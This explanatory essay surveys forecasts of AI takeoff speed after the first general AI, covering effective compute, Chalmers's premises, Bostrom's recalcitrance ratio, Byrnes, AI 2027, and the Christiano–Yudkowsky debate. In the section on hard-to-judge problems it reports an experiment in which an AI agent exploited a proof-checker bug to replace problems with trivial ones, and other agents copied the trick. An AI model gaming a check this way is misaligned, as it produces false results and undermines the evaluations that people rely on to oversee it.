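# After the first general AI system: will capabilities rise quickly, or will hard problems slow them?

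## What the question is and how takeoff is measured

Takeoff is the period between the first AI system with roughly human-level general ability and systems far beyond that level. Its speed is measured by how long this period lasts. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) credits Ray Solomonoff with the first discussion, in 1985, of AI improving AI at an ever-increasing rate. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the classic definition of takeoff in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Forecasters disagree by orders of magnitude about how long takeoff will last. Some expect months, because a human-level system could do AI research itself and so speed up development of the next one. Others expect many years, because a new system would still have to learn specific jobs and because some problems cannot be solved by adding computing power.

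### AGI and superintelligence

Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind use AGI (artificial general intelligence) to mean a system that performs at about the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. Current models far surpass people at some tasks and fall well short at others, a profile that researchers call jagged. A system that reaches the median on nearly all tasks will therefore be far above it on many of them.

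They set a much higher bar for superintelligence, which must outperform large groups of human experts on virtually all cognitive tasks. As a rough picture, they imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts spending ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010. A superintelligence would reliably do better in a year or less. They limit the experts to 2010 technology because people with unlimited time and tools could match a superintelligence at anything by first building one. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, do not qualify because each is superhuman in only one domain.

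The length of takeoff depends a good deal on which level of capability counts as its start. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind and one of Genewein's co-authors, distinguishes "minimal AGI", which can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically do, from "full AGI", which covers the whole range of human cognition, including the invention of new scientific theories. Legg expects three to six years between them, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. On that estimate, if superintelligence arrived seven years after minimal AGI, takeoff would last seven years measured from minimal AGI but one to four years measured from full AGI. Ajeya Cotra writes on the blog Planned Obsolescence that people who expect AGI within a year or two tend to have a milder version of it in mind, which makes the takeoff they expect look longer.

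Industry leaders disagree about whether AGI already exists, and therefore about whether takeoff has begun. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said much the same. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition or a test, and researchers have no generally accepted test. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, requires human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities and expects it in another two to three years, according to *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026).

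### Fast, moderate and slow

*Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, sets out his three speeds of takeoff. A fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. The categories matter because the speed determines which responses are feasible. Legislatures could pass laws, see them fail and pass better ones during a takeoff that lasted decades, but if it lasted only a few days, people would have to rely on precautions they had already taken.

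Writers use different cut-offs for "fast", "moderate" and "slow" takeoffs, so giving the length in months or years is safer than using a label. Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord count a takeoff of months as fast and one of years as slow. A three-year takeoff is therefore slow by their definition but moderate by Bostrom's.

Definitions of takeoff also differ in where they start. In *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, takeoff runs from the full automation of coding to superintelligence, all within 2027 (Lifland and Kokotajlo, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, 2026). Tom Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* uses an earlier starting point, when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2022, and ends takeoff when AI could automate all of them. Much of that period comes before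 AGI, so a takeoff of several years in Davidson's sense is compatible with a very short one in Bostrom's. Cotra finds both of the classic end points hard to pin down and prefers to measure takeoff by how fast physical technology improves.

### Effective compute

Forecasters also need to measure the inputs to AI progress. They usually use effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. If a new training method gets the same result from half the computation, effective compute doubles even if the hardware stays the same.

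Genewein and colleagues estimate its growth from three trends. Better hardware has raised the computing power that a dollar buys by about 1.5 times a year for six decades. Spending on hardware has grown about 2.5 times a year over the last decade. Algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year. The evidence for that last figure includes the cost of matching AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012: the computation needed has fallen to roughly a third with every year that passed. Because the gains compound, the rates multiply:

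1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25

They round this down to tenfold a year. At that pace effective compute grows a thousandfold in three years and ten-billionfold in ten.

The estimate is loose, as Genewein and colleagues acknowledge. Each rate is uncertain, and the errors compound when the rates are multiplied, so the true total could be significantly larger or smaller. One estimate they cite puts algorithmic gains at six times a year, which would raise the product to 22.5. At the original threefold rate, the product would fall to 4.5 if spending on hardware stopped growing. With a fixed stock of chips, only the algorithmic factor would remain. This is the case that matters for a software intelligence explosion, a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress driven by better software alone. AI researchers would have to raise the threefold rate far enough, and for long enough, to make up for the lack of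 hardware growth.

Effective compute measures an input, and nobody knows how much ability each further tenfold increase will add. If each equal step in ability requires ten times as much effective compute as the last, tenfold growth a year produces steady progress and no explosion. If ability rises in proportion to effective compute, it grows exponentially. Genewein and colleagues leave open both possibilities and everything in between.

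We can predict much more confidently that existing abilities will become cheap than that new ones will appear. Even if the cost of a given AI workload falls only fourfold a year, a job that needs $1 billion of computing today would cost about $250,000 in six years. Whether the same trend also produces abilities that no system has now depends on the kind of problem.

### Problems that more compute may not dissolve

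A well-scoped problem has a fixed goal and a quick, reliable check of success. One example is the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture bearing on how the prime numbers are distributed. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that AI systems helped prove it in November 2026, 167 years after Bernhard Riemann posed it, and that a machine verified the proof. Another example is the search for ways to multiply matrices with fewer operations. A computer can check any candidate method, and AI has found improvements here too.

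A problem is open-ended if nobody has fully specified its goal in advance, or if success is slow or expensive to judge, or open to dispute. Hassabis has proposed such a problem as a test, in which an AI system would try to arrive at general relativity from what Einstein had available in the early 1900s. No one at the time could have specified the theory's form in advance. Choosing what a research field should work on next is also open-ended, because it may take a decade to judge the choice, and experts may still disagree. VentureBeat observes that people still set the research agenda, even where machines now find the proofs.

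Whether a task's results can be checked is a separate question from how hard the task is. Mathematicians have failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis for more than a century and a half, but proofs can be checked, so a system can generate a million candidate proofs and keep any that pass. Every doctoral student picks a research topic, well or badly, yet nobody has a check that would sort a million research agendas.

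More compute may fail to dissolve a problem for four reasons, and a single problem can suffer from several of them.

Success may be hard to judge. Any process of training or search needs a signal of what counts as better, and a powerful enough process will exploit the flaws in that signal. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which a group of AI agents had to prove increasingly hard conjectures at a simulated mathematics conference. One agent found a bug in the automated proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly through the group. The task looked well-scoped but lacked a reliable check, so more compute would only have produced more bogus proofs. AI can help write and run better evaluations, but no one yet has a practical test of general ability beyond the human level.

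An AI system may lack a concept it needs to make progress. Alexander Lerchner, another of the DeepMind authors, has proposed that systems that learn mainly from human writing may face an "abstraction barrier", able to recombine human concepts but not to form new ones from raw data. Genewein and colleagues illustrate this with a model trained on as much text as a modern one, but containing only pre-Newtonian science. They think it highly improbable that the model would reason its way to general relativity without calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism to build on. They offer this intuition about a thought experiment as a hypothesis. They also allow that large collectives of human-level systems might achieve superintelligence even if the barrier holds for each member.

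The search space may grow too fast for extra compute to help much. Suppose a problem requires a chain of decisions with 30 options at each step. A chain of *d* decisions has 30<sup>*d*</sup> versions, so ten times the compute extends an exhaustive search by only about two thirds of a step, and a thousand times the compute by about two steps. This is why even a superintelligence could not play provably perfect chess. It would have little need to, because good chess programs play superbly while ignoring nearly all possible continuations. Fast growth is an obstacle only where no good shortcut exists, and for many problems the only way to learn whether one exists is to look for it.

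Finally, the time it takes to observe real-world processes may limit progress. A faster computer can't shorten a five-year study of patients or speed up a chemical reaction. Simulation can sometimes replace observation, but no one can simulate new organisms, economies or long stretches of weather precisely enough. A more capable researcher could still reduce the wait, though not eliminate it, by choosing better experiments and so needing fewer of them.

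### Three questions in one

"How fast will takeoff be?" therefore combines three questions that can have different answers. The first is whether the first general system is proficient at once or must learn each occupation on the job, as a new graduate does. The second is whether its work on AI is self-reinforcing. This depends on the returns to research effort, meaning how many times AI software doubles in efficiency for each doubling of cumulative research effort. The third is which problems remain hard however able the system is.

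The answers can combine in any way. A system might start out as a mediocre researcher and need a year of practice before it sets off a compounding loop of improvement. Another might be excellent on its first day, but progress could fade because each advance is much harder than the last. Or the loop might carry AI far past every human team in mathematics and programming while medicine is still held up by clinical trials. This last case is hard to measure because superintelligence means superiority on virtually all cognitive tasks. A few slow fields could therefore postpone the official end of takeoff until years after AI had transformed everything else.

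Most forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows the work down. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". This milestone differs from AGI and is reached when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without any AI. Genewein and colleagues treat deliberate slowdown as a friction separate from the technical ones. Accidents, misuse or public backlash could lead governments to cap the pace of AI development, while economic and military competition discourages them from doing so. If takeoff lasted ten years because governments had chosen that pace, its length would not be evidence that the technical problems were hard.

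## The case that gains come quickly

Most arguments for a short takeoff start from the observation that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that did all intellectual work better than people do could also design better machines. Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that thinking machines "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", as Muehlhauser records in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012). The statistician I. J. Good later proposed that this would happen through machines designing better machines.

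### Good's ultraintelligent machine

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that would far outdo the cleverest person at every kind of intellectual work. Good argued that it could therefore design better machines, which could do the same, and that the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. He called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it.

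This machine by definition already outperforms every human engineer, so the argument starts well above a median-level AGI and leaves open how long it takes to get from that AGI to this machine.

Good had a different argument for that stretch, based on cost. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he wrote that the main problem was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Going from the lizard to a human baby would multiply the cost many times, but going from the baby to a "baby Newton" would add only a small percentage. People could then educate the machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. By 1965 he was arguing that if anyone could build a machine of ordinary human ability, twice the money would probably be enough to build an ultraintelligent one. On this view, the range of human ability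 is narrow, so a machine that reaches the low end is already close to the high end.

Good guessed in 1962 that all this would happen in 1978, and in 1965 he thought it would more likely than not happen before the end of the century. These wrong predictions suggest that he misjudged how hard the first machine would be to build, but they are much weaker evidence about what happens afterwards. An editor's note at the end of the 1962 essay raised the more relevant doubt that some scientific problems, such as those in psychical research, might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would need a very long time to make progress.

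### Chalmers's premises

Good's paper attracted little academic interest. The philosopher David Chalmers rebuilt the argument from explicit premises, so that opponents would have to choose which one to reject. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, distinguishes "AI", which is at least as intelligent as an average person, from "AI+", which is more intelligent than any person. "AI++" is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

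1. There will be AI, before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. Therefore there will be AI++, before too long.

Chalmers qualifies each line of his argument with "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to build other intelligent systems, such as a war, a law or a lack of motivation. He thinks lack of motivation and active prevention are the most likely to block an intelligence explosion.

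Chalmers defines "soon after" as within decades, so his conclusion could be true even if takeoff is slow by Bostrom's definition. He thinks "within years" would also be reasonable for the later steps, because he expects AI+ systems to run on hardware much faster than brains.

People who debate takeoff assume the first premise, that human-level AI will be built. Chalmers supports it by arguing that people will eventually be able to simulate a brain, and that engineers should be able to produce human-level intelligence faster than evolution did, because evolution had no foresight.

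The second premise depends on how people build the first AI. Some methods of making a human-level mind, such as biological reproduction or copying a brain into software, don't extend to making better ones. A more exact copy of a brain is no cleverer than the original. Machine learning does extend, because engineers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Today's leading systems all come from machine learning, so this premise looks stronger now than it did in 2010. To reject it, an opponent would have to hold that human intelligence happens to lie at the limit of either what is possible or what people can build.

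The third premise, Good's explosion, rests on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that a gain in intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose people build a system 10% more intelligent than themselves. If the thesis holds, that system can build one 10% more intelligent than itself, and so on. If AI++ is a hundred times human intelligence, the figure Chalmers uses for illustration, the sequence reaches it in 49 generations.

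The thesis could fail if returns diminish. In Chalmers's example, a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. These gains compound to only about 21% in total, however many generations follow.

Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious obstacle within the structure of the argument for rapid gains. He replies that small differences in ability seem to produce large differences in what people can design. For example, Turing designed the computer, and an average person would not have. I don't think this example is strong evidence, because it compares two people and doesn't show whether the tenth improvement to a mind would be as easy as the first.

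 The many dimensions along which minds can vary are a better reply, because they offer more ways around a dead end.

Intelligence is also hard to measure. Chalmers notes that if gains are proportionate on one scale, they will not be on another, such as a logarithmic one. He therefore restates the argument without the term "intelligence". The restated argument requires only an ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, and a correlation between that ability and the ones people care about. If better programmers build still better programmers, programming ability will explode. The gains will extend to science or diplomacy only if ability in those fields, or the ability to build systems that have it, rises with programming ability.

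None of this fixes the length of takeoff, which depends on how long a generation lasts. Forty-nine generations take under a year at a week each and about twelve years at three months each. The "speed explosion", which Chalmers traces to Solomonoff's 1985 paper, is an attempt to fill this gap. Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of design work, and that the designers are themselves programs running on the latest computers. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, the next six months:

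2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

Chalmers says physical limits would cut the series short, but four doublings would still take only three years and nine months and leave the designers thinking sixteen times as fast. However, this calculation counts only the thinking involved in making chips, and factories do not speed up along with their designers.

The proportionality thesis is the natural part of the argument to attack, but when Chalmers replied in 2012 to 26 commentaries on the paper, he was mildly disappointed that none had concentrated on it.

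### Effort against difficulty

Bostrom turned the same issue into a ratio in *Superintelligence*:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled design effort that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance is how much effort each further gain takes. While people do the work, optimisation power grows only as fast as companies can hire and spend. Once the system does most of the work on itself, optimisation power rises with its intelligence, and the pace of progress then depends on recalcitrance. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially, and if it falls, growth is faster than exponential. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, the two effects cancel and progress is steady. If it rises faster than that, progress slows down.

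The history of technology doesn't clearly show which of these to expect. *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production*, an essay on how recalcitrance might behave, looks at industries whose costs have fallen exponentially, as computing's have under Moore's law. In those industries, production doubled faster than costs halved, so much of the apparent acceleration came from people putting in more effort rather than from the problems getting easier.

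In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) asks what returns an investment in thinking yields when the gains are reinvested in thinking. A developer can spend resources on more computers, faster computers or better algorithms. These yield cognitive labour, which can produce more of all three. The central question is whether each round yields enough to make the next one larger. Yudkowsky does not claim to have measured this, but proposes that each side of the debate draw its return-on-investment curve and state which historical observations would refute it.

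Yudkowsky draws some of his evidence from human evolution. Brains use a lot of energy, so natural selection enlarges them only while the benefit of the extra tissue outweighs the burden. Hominid brains nevertheless kept growing. Yudkowsky infers that the marginal benefit of a larger brain was increasing, presumably because the brain's wiring was improving at the same time. This is some evidence against steeply diminishing returns in the range between apes and humans. But the benefit here is reproductive success, and a larger brain could have helped its owner reproduce through better hunting or gossip without making its owner proportionately better at designing brains.

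Yudkowsky also objected to the inventor Ray Kurzweil's smooth extrapolations. *Response to Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), a critic's blog post, reproduces Yudkowsky's account of asking Kurzweil about a graph of Moore's law. The graph showed a $1,000 computer matching one human brain, then a thousand, then a billion, all on the same historical trend. That trend came from human engineers working at human speed. If machines with a billion times the power of a brain took over the engineering, there would be no obvious reason for the pace to stay the same.

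### What a digital workforce could do

An AI system no better than a good human researcher would still have advantages that matter for takeoff. Genewein and colleagues list some that grow with computing power. Models can read several books in seconds, and their working memory can be far larger than a person's. More hardware lets them think faster, either by speeding up one line of reasoning or by running many at once. They can also move to a better computer when one becomes available.

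The ability to copy a trained system is probably the strongest reason to expect quick gains. Each human expert takes decades to train, but a developer can copy a digital expert along with everything it has learned. The copies can then pool their later experience by sharing recordings of it, or by averaging the numerical adjustments that training makes to each one. I. J. Good wrote in 1962 that linked machines could act as one and so outperform human committees, which have to rely on speech.

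Genewein and colleagues caution that a system does not always learn to make its own decisions by watching a record of someone else's. They also cite an argument by the computer scientist Neil Lawrence that people form deep abstractions because they communicate so slowly that they must compress what they know. A machine without that constraint might never learn to form them.

How large would the workforce be? Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, work it out from tokens, the fragments of words that language models produce. OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate roughly ten trillion tokens a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens on average in runs of up to eight hours, which Chan and colleagues treat as one researcher's working day:

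10,000,000,000,000 ÷ 500,000 = 20,000,000 researchers

They allow for a tenfold error in either direction, giving a range of 2 million to 200 million. Leading AI companies currently employ thousands of researchers.

The estimate assumes that expert-level systems will cost about as much to run as today's models, and that the company uses all this capacity for research instead of serving customers. Both assumptions are doubtful, but even if an expert-level system cost a hundred times as much per token, the estimate would still be 200,000 researchers. It is weaker in treating tokens as work, because the benchmark measures how much text a model produces in a working day, not how much useful research it does. Chan and colleagues themselves observe that a very large number of mediocre researchers might not replace one genius.

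The automated workforce would also grow without new chips. Chan and colleagues cite estimates that the price of running a model at a given level of ability has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task. If software accounted for the entire fall, a company could multiply its automated staff a hundredfold in about two years at the slow rate and eight months at the fast one. Cheaper hardware accounts for part of the fall, so the true times would be longer. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow a hundredfold. The new automated staff would also work on making AI better and cheaper, which would allow the company to run still more of them.

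Some writers expect such a workforce to transform much more than software. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra's view that an AI civilisation would probably develop molecular nanotechnology or spacecraft approaching the speed of light within a year or two. This forecast goes well beyond what the arithmetic supports, because laboratories and factories would also have to keep up.

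### Byrnes's undiscovered core

In *Foom & Doom 1*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025) predicts an even more abrupt takeoff, and his argument doesn't depend on AI improving itself. He thinks there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that nobody has yet found. In his view, large language models lack it, and developers compensate with enormous amounts of computing power and engineering. He expects that once someone finds it, little work will remain.

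Byrnes's evidence is the human brain. The cortex, its folded outer layer, consists of about 100 million repeating units with broadly the same structure, and he regards it as essentially one learning algorithm that starts with no knowledge. The instructions for building it fit into a small genome, and evolution changed little between chimpanzees and humans. Yet humans used this one design to invent farming, science and rockets. Byrnes concludes that a comparable algorithm could learn any occupation as people do, without engineers preparing training data for each one. He guesses that a single gaming graphics card would be enough to train it to human level.

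Neuroscientists disagree about whether the brain relies on one learning algorithm. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* contrasts this hypothesis, which draws on the cortex's uniform architecture, with the view that the brain is a messy collection of specialised mechanisms that evolved separately. If the second view is right, researchers will have to find many mechanisms instead of one algorithm, and will probably find them gradually.

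Byrnes estimates that getting from the new approach's first impressive result to superintelligence will take 0 to 30 person-years of work. Thirty researchers could do even the upper amount in a year. By superintelligence he means a system that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially all domains, a somewhat lower bar than outperforming large groups of experts. He compares the new approach to AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself. In his view, a system like this, with no human examples to imitate, needs a lot of work to become competent but very little more to become superhuman. The history of Go programs weakens the analogy, because as a group they took many years to improve from amateur to champion level.

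Byrnes asks those who expect a smoother path what would slow progress down. A critic can argue that if any one ingredient were an easy source of ability, researchers would already have exhausted it and something else would be the limit, but this argument cannot apply to every ingredient. Some bottleneck would have to let the system do impressive things yet keep it below superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of work. Byrnes cannot think of one, and he adds that researchers who got stuck could consult some 100,000 existing papers on how the brain works. The obvious candidate for such a bottleneck is efficiency, because the first version of the algorithm might need a thousand times the brain's computing power, and closing that gap could take years.

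Byrnes argues that nobody has found the core yet because a valuable idea can go undiscovered for a long time, even if it looks simple in hindsight. Suitcases got wheels many years after someone could have added them, and researchers were confused about causal inference for decades until Judea Pearl and others supplied an elegant framework. Byrnes also expects language models to help find the next approach only in the way ordinary research software does. That expectation looks less plausible now that AI systems have produced original mathematics, such as the proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow that Genewein and colleagues mention.

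### AI 2027 puts dates on the argument

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) turned the general case into a timetable in *AI 2027*. They extrapolated trends, ran about 25 tabletop exercises and collected comments from more than 100 people, then wrote a period-by-period scenario about a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose rivals are three to nine months behind.

In the AI 2027 scenario, AI agents in mid-2025 take instructions like employees and sometimes save programmers days of work, but often bungle simple tasks. By late 2025 OpenBrain is building the largest data centres in the world. Its next model, Agent-1, takes 4 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations to train, 200 times as many as GPT-4. AI takes over coding entirely in 2027, which gives the company the self-amplifying ability that Chalmers described. By October it is running 330,000 copies of a superhuman AI researcher, each thinking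 57 times as fast as a person, and superintelligence follows before the end of the year.

Those copies would do about 1.6 million person-years of research in October alone, more than 50,000 times what Byrnes thinks reaching superintelligence requires. *AI 2027* predicts fast progress because an enormous workforce gets through the enormous amount of work that remains, while Byrnes predicts it because he thinks hardly any work remains. Evidence that research cannot be divided among so many workers would therefore weaken the *AI 2027* forecast but not Byrnes's.

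Kokotajlo and colleagues compare their task to predicting the course of a third world war. They chose 2027 because they thought it the most likely year, though their median estimates were somewhat later. The AI Futures Project has since moved its forecasts to later dates, but in its 2026 update it again expects superhuman AI researchers in 2027.

### What has to be true

A takeoff of months by way of automated research depends on the following assumptions:

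- Each gain in ability brings a large enough gain in the ability to design AI, and the next improvement does not become harder faster than the workforce grows.
- Expert-level systems are cheap enough to run in very large numbers, and research can be divided among them.
- Experiments, training runs and the supply of data can keep pace with the researchers while the stock of chips stays the same.
- No essential part of the research remains dependent on people.
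- Skill at AI research carries over to nearly all other cognitive work, either directly or through the systems that the AI researchers build.
- Nobody deliberately slows the process down.

Byrnes's route to quick gains requires that a simple core of intelligence exists, that someone finds it, and that the system stays unimpressive until it is almost finished. It doesn't require a vast workforce or self-improvement.

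## The case for rapid progress without a sudden jump

Paul Christiano, who helped invent the feedback training behind modern chatbots, argued in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds* against the kind of late surprise that Byrnes predicts. He expected weaker systems to be worth a great deal of money and to transform the world before anyone built a superintelligence. This view became known as "slow takeoff", although Christiano thought the change would take only a few years.

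### Weaker systems come first

Christiano started from the premise that developers will build AI that is "merely very powerful" some time before they build anything stronger. Few people would dispute that. He also claimed that the weaker system will already affect the economy almost as much as the stronger one, and this claim is contested.

He supported this step with an argument about incentives. Suppose a company can raise enough money to train a system capable of taking over the world. Six months earlier, someone could have raised half as much, trained a system that could only transform the economy, and earned enormous profits for six months. Investors would be foolish to forgo those profits, so somebody will build the weaker system first. Economic growth would then pass through 30% a year on its way to 3,000%, whereas in a sudden takeoff it would jump straight from 3% to 3,000%.

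Christiano applied the same reasoning to self-improvement. An AI that is mediocre at improving AI will come before one that is great at it, and will speed up the better one's development. For any given date of superintelligence, a gradual takeoff therefore means more disruption in the years before it.

### The doubling test

Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output, the total value of everything the world's economies produce, doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. At the recent rate of about 3%, doubling takes more than two decades.

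Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report*, the full version of his compute-centric study, restates the test as the ratio of each doubling time to the next. If output doubles in 24 years, then 8, then 2, then 1, the ratios are 3, 4 and 2. Davidson counts a ratio of 4 or more as fast and 2 or less as slow. Christiano's best guess in 2017 was a ratio of about 2.

That guess has some historical precedent. World output took 223 years to double in the period ending in 1820, then 83 years, then 33, so the ratios between successive doubling times were 2.7 and 2.5. No ratio since 1913 has reached 2. The only plausible precedent for a ratio above 4 is around the beginning of farming.

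Even a slow takeoff by this test would feel very fast. If each doubling takes half as long as the last, a four-year doubling is followed by a two-year doubling and then a one-year doubling, so the economy quadruples in the three years after the first doubling. The post *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* argues that people will predictably take the label to mean that AI is far off, and recommends "smooth" and "sharp" instead.

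The result of the test also depends on how fast AI output grows. A comment under *a slow takeoff might still look fast*, apparently by Christiano, covers the case where AI is a perfect substitute for human workers, so total output is human output plus AI output. Suppose AI output triples every year. In the year it grows from matching human output to three times human output, the total rises from two to four times human output, which is the first doubling within a year. Four years before AI matched human output, it produced only 1/81 as much as people, so the total also roughly doubled over those four years. Tripling each year is therefore close to the boundary between a slow and a fast takeoff.

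The commenter thought AI output was already growing faster than that, and raised their estimate of the chance of a fast takeoff from 30% to between 40% and 50%. They put most of that probability on cases close to the boundary between fast and slow, and less than 10% on a truly abrupt jump. Work that needs both people and AI would slow the takeoff, because AI could not expand it alone.

### Davidson's model of the feedback

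Davidson published a model of this process in January 2023, and its numbers reflect what seemed reasonable then. The model ranks AI systems by the effective compute used to train them. Systems trained with more of it can do a larger share of cognitive tasks. An AI system counts as able to do a task if organisations could profitably adapt their work to use it for that task within a year.

The model then runs in a loop, which the slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* break into separate chains of cause and effect:

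1. Better AI can do more tasks, so it earns more and attracts more investment.
2. Developers spend the investment on larger training runs.
3. AI also does more of the research on chips and algorithms, which makes both improve faster.
4. Effective compute grows faster as a result, and the next systems can do still more tasks.

The length of takeoff depends first on the gap in effective compute between AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that can do all of them. Davidson's estimates of this gap ranged from a factor of ten to a factor of a billion, with the most weight around 10,000. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows tenfold a year. At that rate, a 10,000-fold increase takes four years even if AI contributes nothing to research. Davidson's central estimate for takeoff, which includes AI's contribution to research, was about three years.

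It also depends on how badly the remaining human and physical work holds everything else back. Davidson used a standard economic formula in which plentiful inputs can only partly replace scarce ones. A simplified version, with equal weights on physical capital *K* and cognitive labour *L*, shows the effect:

output = (½ × *K*<sup>−0.5</sup> + ½ × *L*<sup>−0.5</sup>)<sup>−2</sup>

If both inputs start at 1, output is 1. Increasing cognitive labour alone a hundredfold raises output to only 3.3, and unlimited cognitive labour raises it to 4. Davidson likewise found that unlimited cognitive labour would increase world output only about fourfold until physical capital or technology improved. The AI workforce could therefore be huge for some time while the economy remained much smaller than that workforce would suggest.

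AI research needs fewer factories than the rest of the economy, so Davidson expected it to move faster. He put the time from AGI to superintelligence at one to twelve months. His AGI can do virtually all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional, a higher bar than the median person. In a rough illustration, 20,000 good researchers take two years to double the efficiency of AI software, which is 40,000 researcher-years. Davidson assumed that a doubling would be a hundred times harder by the time AGI arrived, and that a tenth of the computing power used to train the first AGI would run 100 million copies of it:

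4,000,000 researcher-years ÷ 100,000,000 researchers = 0.04 years

That is about two weeks, which Davidson rounded up to about a month. The calculation assumes that 100 million researchers can divide the work without getting in each other's way or running short of computing power for experiments.

Davidson was very unsure of his estimate of about three years. He gave a 10% chance that going from 20% to 100% of tasks would take under three months, a 25% chance of under a year, 50% of under three years and 80% of under ten. He said these probabilities were still in flux.

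The model's dates are outdated. Its central run reached human-level AI in 2043, and Davidson guessed that investors would recognize AI's importance around 2034, which they already have. His later work models a software intelligence explosion, without the growth in chips and investment that the 2023 model included. These changes affect the date of takeoff more than the argument that it would be continuous.

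However, the model cannot show that progress will be continuous, because it assumes a steady relationship between effective compute and ability. If Byrnes is right that a different kind of algorithm could reach human level on one graphics card, developers would skip most of the model's stages.

### Yudkowsky's objections

Yudkowsky went through Christiano's essay line by line in September 2021, and the two later argued about it for hours in an online chat. Scott Alexander summarises their dispute in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* and notes that Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

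Yudkowsky's main objection was that a technology can have nearly all the ingredients of its successor but almost none of the successor's impact. A year before Bitcoin, there was no cryptocurrency with 95% of Bitcoin's ideas and a tenth of its transactions. Chimpanzees have most of the machinery of a human brain, but they have not developed even a tenth of the technology needed to reach the Moon.

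Christiano had already argued in the essay that evolution selected chimpanzees for survival and reproduction, so their technological ability could stay near zero and then leap as a side effect of something else. Companies, by contrast, train AI to be useful, and he expected them to give up speed or low cost to get general ability as early as they can. Yudkowsky answered that natural selection got from an ape to a human with fairly few genetic changes, so there must be small changes that greatly widen a mind's abilities, whatever the designer is aiming at.

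I. J. Good's claim that the step from baby to Newton takes little extra effort rests on a similar intuition. But even if such a change exists, AI developers might find partial versions of it first, especially if thousands of people are looking.

The two also disagreed about DeepMind's record. Yudkowsky cited AlphaGo and AlphaFold 2 as jumps that believers in smooth progress had failed to foresee. Christiano expected progress in Go to look fairly regular, allowing for the change from lone programmers to a large, well-funded team, though he admitted he did not know the history in detail. He argued that jumps are easier in fields where few people have spent much money, and that the first transformative AI would have to compete with an industry that had already invested trillions of dollars. This is probably his best reply, because it explains the surprises and gives a reason to expect fewer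 of them. It would not rule out a jump from a neglected approach of the kind Byrnes has in mind.

Yudkowsky compared AI self-improvement to a nuclear pile. If each neutron leads to 0.999 further neutrons, the reaction dies out, and if it leads to 1.001, the reaction grows without limit. A tiny improvement in AI might cross a similar threshold. The comparison leaves out how long each round of improvement takes. At a factor of 1.001, a quantity needs 693 rounds to double, which is quick if a round lasts a fraction of a second but takes almost 58 years if it lasts a month. Crossing the threshold would cause a sudden jump only if rounds of AI research were very short or each brought a large gain.

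In Christiano's own account, progress could speed up without crossing a hidden threshold. At some point AI would make the whole research effort, including the people, twice as productive. The next doubling might take six months and the one after that three. If the intervals kept halving, as in Solomonoff's speed explosion, they would add up to only twelve months, so the process could go extremely far within a year without any jump.

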